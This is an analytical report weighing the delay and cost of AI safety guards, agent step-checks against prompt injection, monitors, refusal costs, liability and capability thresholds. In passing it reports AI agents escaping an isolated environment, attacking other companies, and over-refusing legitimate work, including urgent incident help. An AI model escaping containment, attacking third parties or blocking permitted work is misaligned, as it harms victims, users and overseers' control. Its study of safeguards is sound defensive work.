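A guard may not need to reason while a user waits. Sai and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a plain classifier, took 0.11 seconds but scored 8.24 points lower than CoLaGuard on F1. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a guard misses harmful text or flags harmless text. The two guards were trained on different data, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

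Sreedhar and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same base model on the same examples with and without reasoning. On standard safety tests, reasoning raised F1 from 83.2 to 84.1, and one sentence of reasoning did as well as the full version. They also trained a guard on both kinds of example, so that an instruction could switch its reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it scored 84.7. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on reasoning, which the developer pays for in advance, rather than from reasoning about each request.

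Reasoning helped more when the guard had to apply rules it had not seen in training, such as a ban on financial advice. F1 on these rules rose from 84.5 to 87.8 with reasoning, but only to 85.4 when the reasoning was limited to one sentence. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that a guard can skip reasoning if its rules stay the same and gains more from it when they change.

### Agents

An agent's user is mostly waiting for a finished task, so time to first token matters less and total time matters more. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a small guard that reads the agent's instructions, history and proposed action, and judges the action before it runs. The test, AgentDojo, gives agents ordinary tasks and exposes them to prompt injection.

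Each StepGuard check took 599.9 milliseconds, and the agent needed 4.22 checks per task on average, so the guard added 2.53 seconds per task. That was 7.24% of the total task time, which was about 35 seconds, or a little over eight seconds per tool call. The share of successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. StepGuard did less well on a second test, AgentDyn, where the share of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3% and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 73.3% to 66.7%.

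Delays add up across steps because an agent usually needs the result of one action before it can choose the next. At StepGuard's speed, checks would take two minutes in a task with 200 tool calls. A guard that reasoned for ten seconds per call would add 33 minutes to the same task and more than double the time of the short AgentDojo tasks.

The same guard is more noticeable in a faster agent because its delay takes up a larger share of the task time. If the agent and its tools took only two seconds per call instead of nearly eight, StepGuard's 0.6 seconds would be 23% of the task time.

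Wrong verdicts also add delay. ShieldAgent, one of the rival guards in the comparison, took 0.9 seconds per check, but the agent it guarded needed 5.86 checks per task, and the guard accounted for 12% of the total time. In another of the researchers' tests, ShieldAgent recognized only 42% of safe actions as safe. The extra checks presumably came from the agent trying something else after the guard blocked a harmless action.

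Waiting is easiest to justify before an action that nobody can undo. If an agent edits a file and the software keeps the old version, the check can run while the agent moves on, and the software can restore the file if the check finds a problem. If the agent sends money or deletes the only copy of a database, a later verdict comes too late to prevent the harm. If five of the 200 tool calls are irreversible, a ten-second guard that blocks only those five adds 50 seconds to the task, less than half the delay from running StepGuard on every call. The heavily checked payment agent described earlier also waits at only one point.

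Some actions are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Even a web search sends text to an outside server, so an agent could leak a customer's data in a query and nobody could retrieve it. A developer could treat any request that leaves its own systems as irreversible, but it would then have to hold many more calls for checking, with less time for each.

Checks after the fact are still useful. Zheng and colleagues designed StepGuard to audit finished tasks as well. OpenAI's monitors, which work while an agent is running, flagged September's escape from an isolated environment within 15 minutes. An agent working at the AgentDojo pace makes more than 100 tool calls in that time, so a monitor this fast can stop a long attack but not a payment.

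Uber's guardrail checks the request and the final response, so it adds two short waits however long the task is. Pal and colleagues say that it doesn't inspect the actions in between, so those are left to other safeguards. An agent could send the wrong refund, and the guardrail could miss it if the final response looked acceptable.

### Developer interfaces

A company that builds its product on an API decides how long its users can wait, and the model's developer may not know that limit. A delay that would ruin one customer's product may not matter to another customer.

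Live voice can probably bear the least delay. People in conversation usually answer each other within a few tenths of a second, so a half-second wait for the first token is noticeable. An input check therefore has to run alongside the model, and the product can't hold back 25 tokens before it starts to speak. Speech is slower than reading, at about two or three words a second, while the model may write 33 tokens a second. If the product checks the first eight tokens before speaking, which takes about 0.3 seconds, it can check the rest of the answer before the voice reaches it.

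Nobody is waiting for the answers in an overnight job, such as summarising a million old support tickets. The developer can hold each answer until a guard has read all of it, and can use guards that reason at length in large batches. ARBITER took 33 seconds to process a batch of 50, which would be too long for a chat but makes no difference to a result due in the morning. The only limit is the amount of computing required, which batching reduces.

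If a developer let customers choose between fast and thorough checks, an attacker would choose the fast ones. It seems safer to let the customer's time limit decide how the developer checks for ordinary problems, such as rude or off-topic answers, but to hold answers on the most dangerous subjects until they pass a check, whatever the customer prefers. A probe makes this practical because almost any product can tolerate its 25-millisecond delay.

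Customers may add their own checks to the developer's. If the developer and the customer each check the input and the output, one after another, and each check takes 60 milliseconds, the user waits an extra 0.24 seconds. The customer can save some time by checking the request while the API call is running, as long as the model can't act before the check finishes. The customer usually can't use a method like that of Zhang and colleagues, because hosted models don't normally expose their activations, so it has to check the output with a separate model that reads the text again.

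The customer knows what its product is for. A general-purpose guard caught 57.3% of the off-topic requests in Uber's benchmark, while one given Uber's own description of its agents caught 93.5%. No developer could write such a description for every customer. It is therefore worth having both a developer's check for dangers that are the same everywhere and a customer's check that enforces its own rules.

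In the NVIDIA experiments, reasoning helped most with customers' own rules, because the guard has usually not seen them in training. A customer that can tolerate the delay can leave reasoning on. One with a live product could start with it on, collect the verdicts, and train a faster guard on them once the rules stop changing.

The last table lists the delay limits and the checks that fit within them. The figures for chat and voice are rough estimates based on reading and conversation speeds, and the others come from the tests and calculations above.

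| Product | What sets the limit | Rough limit | Checks that block | Checks that run alongside or afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The wait for the first word, then reading speed | About half a second, then 0.2 s per token | Fast input check started with the model; probe or small classifier on the text as it streams | Reasoning guards and human review of flagged conversations |
| Agents | Total task time | No fixed limit; StepGuard added 2.5 s to a task of about 32 s | Step check before irreversible actions, with a slower guard if there are few of them | Step check on reversible actions; review of the whole task |
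| APIs | The customer's own product | A few tenths of a second for live voice, under 0.1 s per check at Uber, hours for overnight jobs | Probes on dangerous subjects for everyone; the customer's own guard; reasoning guards for overnight jobs | Shadow-mode testing of new rules; reasoning guards for live products |

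## Weighing a safeguard's cost against the harm it prevents

A safeguard can be cheap and quick enough for a product and still cost more than the harm it prevents. To compare the cost with the harm, a developer has to express both in dollars per query. The safeguard's cost per query is the extra computing, *oc*, plus the cost of false refusals, *rv*, where *r* is the increase in the share of queries that the product wrongly refuses and *v* is the cost of each false refusal.

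The benefit is the drop in expected harm. Let *H* be the cost of a harm and *m* the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability that a query leads to it. The safeguard is worth adopting if

*oc* + *rv* < *mH*.

The rule also works for training, where it is easier to apply to a model's whole lifetime. Ignoring refusals, $5 million of safety training is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $100 million harm during that lifetime by more than five percentage points.

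### Learned Hand's test

Judge Learned Hand set out a rule for weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents in a 1947 negligence case. The barge *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and sunk with nobody aboard, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether her owner shared the blame. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the injury if she did (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand thought it fair to expect somebody aboard during working hours in a harbor crowded with wartime traffic.

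Unlike Hand's formula, the safeguard rule uses *m*, the part of the probability that the precaution removes. A classifier that stops half of the dangerous requests gets credit for preventing half of the expected harm.

This kind of test can require a safeguard even against an unlikely harm. In 1966 the Privy Council in London decided a case about a ship that had leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, where the oil caught fire and damaged other ships. The judges thought a fire very unlikely, but they held the ship's charterer liable because the possible damage was great and stopping the leak would have cost nothing. A run-time check with a 1% overhead isn't free, but the overhead is small enough to raise the question of whether the check should be used even against very unlikely harms.

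### One harm in a trillion queries

Suppose again that a query costs one cent to answer, and that the harm is a cyberattack that does $100 million of damage. A safeguard with a 1% overhead, the figure Anthropic reports for its newer classifiers, adds $0.0001 to each query, so it breaks even if it prevents one such attack per trillion queries. The 23.7% overhead of the 2025 classifiers adds $0.00237 to each query, so they break even at one attack prevented per 42 billion queries.

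At ChatGPT's volume of three billion messages a day, the 1% safeguard pays for itself if it prevents one such attack every 11 months, and the 23.7% safeguard if it prevents one every two weeks.

A safeguard that causes false refusals must prevent more harm to justify its cost. The 2025 classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. If each false refusal costs ten cents, the increase costs $0.00038 per query, nearly four times the computing cost of a 1% safeguard. The table gives the break-even point for each combination.

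| Safeguard | Computing per query | Refusals per query | Total | Pays if it averts one $100 million harm per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% overhead, 0.38% refused | $0.00237 | $0.00038 | $0.00275 | 36 billion queries |
| 1% overhead, 0.38% refused (hypothetical) | $0.0001 | $0.00038 | $0.00048 | 208 billion queries |
| 1% overhead, 0.05% refused | $0.0001 | $0.00005 | $0.00015 | 667 billion queries |

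Refusals made up about a seventh of the cost of the 2025 design. In the hypothetical second row, where engineers cut only the computing cost, they make up almost four fifths. Lowering the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% then saves $0.00033 per query, more than removing the computing cost altogether. A developer whose safeguard is already cheap should therefore probably work on accuracy next.

### What a refusal costs

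Ten cents per false refusal is an assumption, but a developer could estimate its own figure from lost customers. If one false refusal in 1,000 drives away a subscriber who would have brought in another $100 of profit, the average false refusal costs the developer ten cents. This doesn't include the user's loss.

The loss from a refusal, *v*, varies a great deal between requests. Someone who asks for a poem and gets a refusal can rephrase, but closed models refused to help Hugging Face during the attack on its servers, when it urgently needed help. Anthropic lowers *v* by having a weaker model answer the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag, so the user gets a worse answer instead of none.

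Interrupting an agent is more expensive. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that its checks on GPT-6 Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. If a false alarm ends an overnight task that has used $10 of computing, the customer loses the money and the night. Letting the user approve the action reduces the loss to a few minutes, but it only works for checks against an agent's mistakes, because a user who wants the harmful result would approve it.

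### Why developers can't simply compute it

Companies know *o*, *c* and *r* fairly well and can make a reasonable guess at *v*, but *m* is hard to estimate. Suppose ChatGPT ran for a year without the safeguard, handling about 1.1 trillion messages, and no $100 million attack resulted. When an event hasn't happened in *N* trials, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*N*, which here is 2.7 per trillion. At that rate, a 1% safeguard that stopped every attack would be worth 2.7 times its computing cost, so a year without such an attack couldn't show that the safeguard was a waste of money.

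Breaking *m* into parts helps a little. It is the product of

1. the share of queries that are serious attempts to cause the harm,
2. the share of those attempts that the safeguard newly stops, and
3. the chance that a successful attempt leads to harm that would not otherwise have happened.

Developers can measure only the share of attempts that a safeguard stops. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so they stopped an additional 82% or so of attempts. Suppose the cheaper system does as well, and that one ChatGPT message in 100 million is a serious attempt. There would then be 30 serious attempts a day, or 10,000 in 11 months, and the safeguard would stop about 8,200 of them. It would cover its computing cost if at least one of those would have led to a $100 million harm.

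Security experts can at least discuss a figure like that. But the attacks were hand-picked, and a blocked attacker may turn to another model. If half of the blocked attackers would succeed elsewhere, one in 4,100 must have been capable of the harm for the safeguard to be worth its cost.

The rarest harms are a further difficulty, because they can dominate the total. The frequencies in the next table are invented.

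| Harm | Cost | Frequency without the safeguard | Expected harm per query | Time for ChatGPT to reach one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice that costs a user money | $1,000 | one per 10 million queries | $0.0001 | 5 minutes |
| Cyberattack on a large company | $100 million | one per trillion | $0.0001 | 11 months |
| Engineered epidemic | $1 trillion | one per quadrillion | $0.001 | about 900 years |

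The epidemic accounts for five sixths of the expected harm, and it is the only row that nobody could check against experience. If its frequency is ten times higher or lower than the guess, the expected harm from epidemics ranges from $0.0001, the price of a 1% safeguard, to $0.01, the price of the whole answer. Even months spent refining the first two rows would barely change the result.

### Harm that falls on other people

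Hand's test counts all the harm, whoever suffers it. A company that looks only at its own accounts counts the part it expects to pay for. If that share is *s*, the company gains from the safeguard only when

*oc* + *rv* < *s* × *mH*.

The table shows how often a safeguard must avert a $100 million harm before it pays for the developer.

| Share of the harm the developer bears | 1% overhead, 0.05% refused | 23.7% overhead, 0.38% refused |
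|---|---|---|
| 100% | one per 667 billion queries | one per 36 billion |
| 10% | one per 67 billion | one per 3.6 billion |
| 1% | one per 6.7 billion | one per 360 million |

Suppose the cheaper safeguard would prevent one such attack every two months at ChatGPT's volume. Over the 180 billion queries in that period, it would cost $27 million, including the cost of refusals, and prevent $100 million in harm. A developer that bears 1% of the harm would save $1 million, so running the safeguard would lose it $26 million.

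Refusals lose the developer sales, so a developer guided by profit will tend to care more about false refusals than about missed attacks.

Monitoring the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face would have cost OpenAI money, while much of the damage from leaving it unmonitored fell on another firm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments for interventions that "shift incentives".

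Bankruptcy limits how much of the cost of harm the law can shift to a company. A company worth $100 billion can pay for at most a tenth of the damage from a $1 trillion epidemic, even if a court finds it fully liable. In the invented example above, the epidemic made up most of the expected harm, so liability would be weakest for the largest part of that harm.

### What developers have had to pay so far

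The largest published penalties for AI developers are European. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €50 million in sales could lose 30% of a year's revenue.

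A maximum fine of 3% would cost Anthropic about $1 billion on the $33 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026, and more on the full year's revenue. A safeguard that adds 1% to a serving bill like Anthropic's in early 2026 costs about $48 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of the maximum fine by about five percentage points. A 20% overhead costs about $950 million a year, so fines alone would justify it only if the maximum fine were almost certain without the safeguard and very unlikely with it.

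The fine would also be capped at $1 billion whether an attack caused $1 billion in damage or an epidemic caused $1 trillion. Losing access to the European market could cost a developer more than the fine. If a fifth of its revenue came from the EU, three months without access would cost it 5% of a year's revenue.

The European Commission sent its first binding requests for information under the EU AI Act on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers, so some penalties are for secrecy rather than harm. cash.ch reports that the EU has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about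 their agents' attacks on other companies, and that developers must report such incidents to it immediately.

For some harms, the EU doesn't weigh costs. Its ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply on December 2, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

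California sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The court has yet to rule on these allegations. If the state wins, the cost to OpenAI will reflect incidents whose victims might never have sued.

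Individuals have sued over what chatbots told them. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking seizure medication, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to confidential settlements with families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for teenagers' suicides and self-harm. A confidential settlement raises *s* for the companies that pay it but gives other developers no figure to use for *H*.

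Insurance could supply such a figure. An insurer that covered a developer for harm to others would have to estimate the expected harm and charge for it, and could offer a lower premium to a developer with better safeguards. The developer would then see the benefit of a safeguard in its premium every year, instead of after a disaster. So far insurers have been wary, which is understandable because they have no better data on *m* than developers do. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, and press reports put OpenAI's coverage for new AI risks at no more than $300 million, less than a third of a $1 billion harm.

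### Capability thresholds

Given these difficulties, the leading developers say they choose safeguards mainly by what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published frontier safety policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Many of these policies also commit the company to stop developing a model if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

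OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at two levels of dangerous capability, regardless of what the safeguards cost. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Astra had built a working attack on a hardened browser that let it run commands on the underlying computer, and had combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI added training and monitoring, and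 limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

OpenAI still takes probability into account. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers harms that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion in a single incident. OpenAI estimates how severe and how likely such harms would be from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. But it uses those estimates to define capability tiers, then bases its decisions on the tier a model reaches, with a safety margin. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In an entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company describes sorting risks into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable, according to their likelihood and their impact on users, the public and OpenAI.

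The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. In a cost-benefit analysis, the baseline would be today's tools, including rivals' models, so a safeguard would have less benefit if an attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere. Because the tier's baseline is fixed, a developer can't use a rival's carelessness to justify weaker safeguards.

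OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, however, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would do so only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its own safeguards more protective.

### Prices inside an error measure

A threshold determines whether a model needs a safeguard, but the developer still has to decide how readily the safeguard should intervene. A safeguard that intervenes more readily misses fewer attacks but refuses more requests. Google DeepMind's work on probes for Gemini is a rare case where a developer has published this tradeoff.

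Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's cut-off to minimise the same weighted error they used to rank classifiers. The weights are 50 for blocking an ordinary harmless request, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for blocking a harmless security question that resembles an attack. The researchers consider an occasional block on security questions acceptable.

An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The probes then blocked fewer ordinary requests but let through so many attacks that the team changed the weight. The table compares results for the probe design the team selected.

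| | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Given the cost of a false refusal and the rate of attacks, these weights imply a dollar cost for a missed attack. Weighting false alarms at 50 and missed attacks at 5 treats one percentage point of false alarms as being as bad as ten percentage points of missed attacks. Suppose a false refusal costs ten cents and one request in a million is an attack. In a million requests, one percentage point of false alarms is 10,000 refusals, which cost $1,000, and ten percentage points of missed attacks is a tenth of an attack. The weights are therefore right if a missed attack costs $10,000 on average, for instance because one in 10,000 causes $100 million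 of damage. The earlier weights would be right if a missed attack cost $2,000.

If attacks were a hundred times rarer, the same weights would imply $1 million per missed attack. Whether the weights are too strict or too lenient depends on how often attacks occur, which the developer doesn't know. Writing the weights down at least lets other people argue about them. The low weight on security questions also burdens the people who ask them, since the selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short ones, nearly ten times the rate for ordinary requests. If a refusal harms a security professional far more than a casual user, a weight of 2 is too low.

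### Thresholds against cost-benefit analysis

Thresholds depend on facts that a developer can test. OpenAI could find out whether Astra was able to break into a hardened browser, but no test could show whether it would cause one catastrophe per trillion queries or one per quadrillion. Given that uncertainty, a manager who wants to release a model can usually find an assumption that makes the calculation favor release. A threshold that the company published before the model existed is harder to manipulate. It also protects strangers as well as customers, since it doesn't depend on who would pay for the harm.

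According to cash.ch, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters that companies' warnings about their own systems might be marketing, but that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous.

Thresholds are limited as a safeguard because the developer usually writes them, judges whether a model has crossed them, and can change them. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves a lot to judgement. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its own safety advisers. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which shows that a company can withdraw even a central promise.

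Outsiders have only a partial view of these decisions. OpenAI gave four organisations access as embedded assessors in November 2026. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' scope is narrow and that only two seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

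Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed industry-wide thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. This would make it harder for one company to change its own threshold, and would spare careful companies part of the competitive disadvantage that OpenAI says its September pause caused.

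Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can point out that thresholds leave out smaller harms that add up. OpenAI's framework concerns harms above $1 billion or 50 deaths in a single incident. A thousand separate cases in which a chatbot did $1 million of damage would total $1 billion, but none would reach the threshold. The lawsuits over medical advice and suicide concern smaller, separate harms like these. A threshold also gives no reason to protect a model just below it, even when a 1% safeguard would prevent far more harm than it costs, or to stop adding safeguards above it, even when the refusals do more damage than the remaining risk. OpenAI accepted that Astra's safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and it plans to keep adjusting them. To do that well, it has to compare the friction with the harm prevented.

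The comparison is only as good as the guess for *m*, but this is a weaker objection to a break-even point than to a single number. A developer needs to judge only whether the safeguard would prevent at least one $100 million attack per 667 billion queries, not how often its model would cause one. For a cheap safeguard, many plausible guesses will fall on the same side of the break-even point. When plausible guesses fall on both sides, as in the epidemic row of the invented table, the analysis settles very little and a threshold is the more honest way to decide.

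The two methods can also work together. A developer or regulator can decide how much expected harm it will tolerate, then derive the safeguard that a given capability requires. Suppose people make 10,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and each attempt that gets through has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 million of damage. Without a safeguard, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If the tolerance is $5 million, the safeguard must stop 95% of attempts. If a new model doubles the one in 10,000 chance, the safeguard must stop 97.5%. The inputs are still uncertain, but the result is a requirement that testers can check before release.

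OpenAI is moving towards documents that could weigh a safeguard's cost against the harm it prevents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The paper describes full *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process and said that its new requirements slowed its releases. If a safety case stated the tolerated harm, the assumed number of attempts and the required block rate, an outside assessor could dispute each figure separately.
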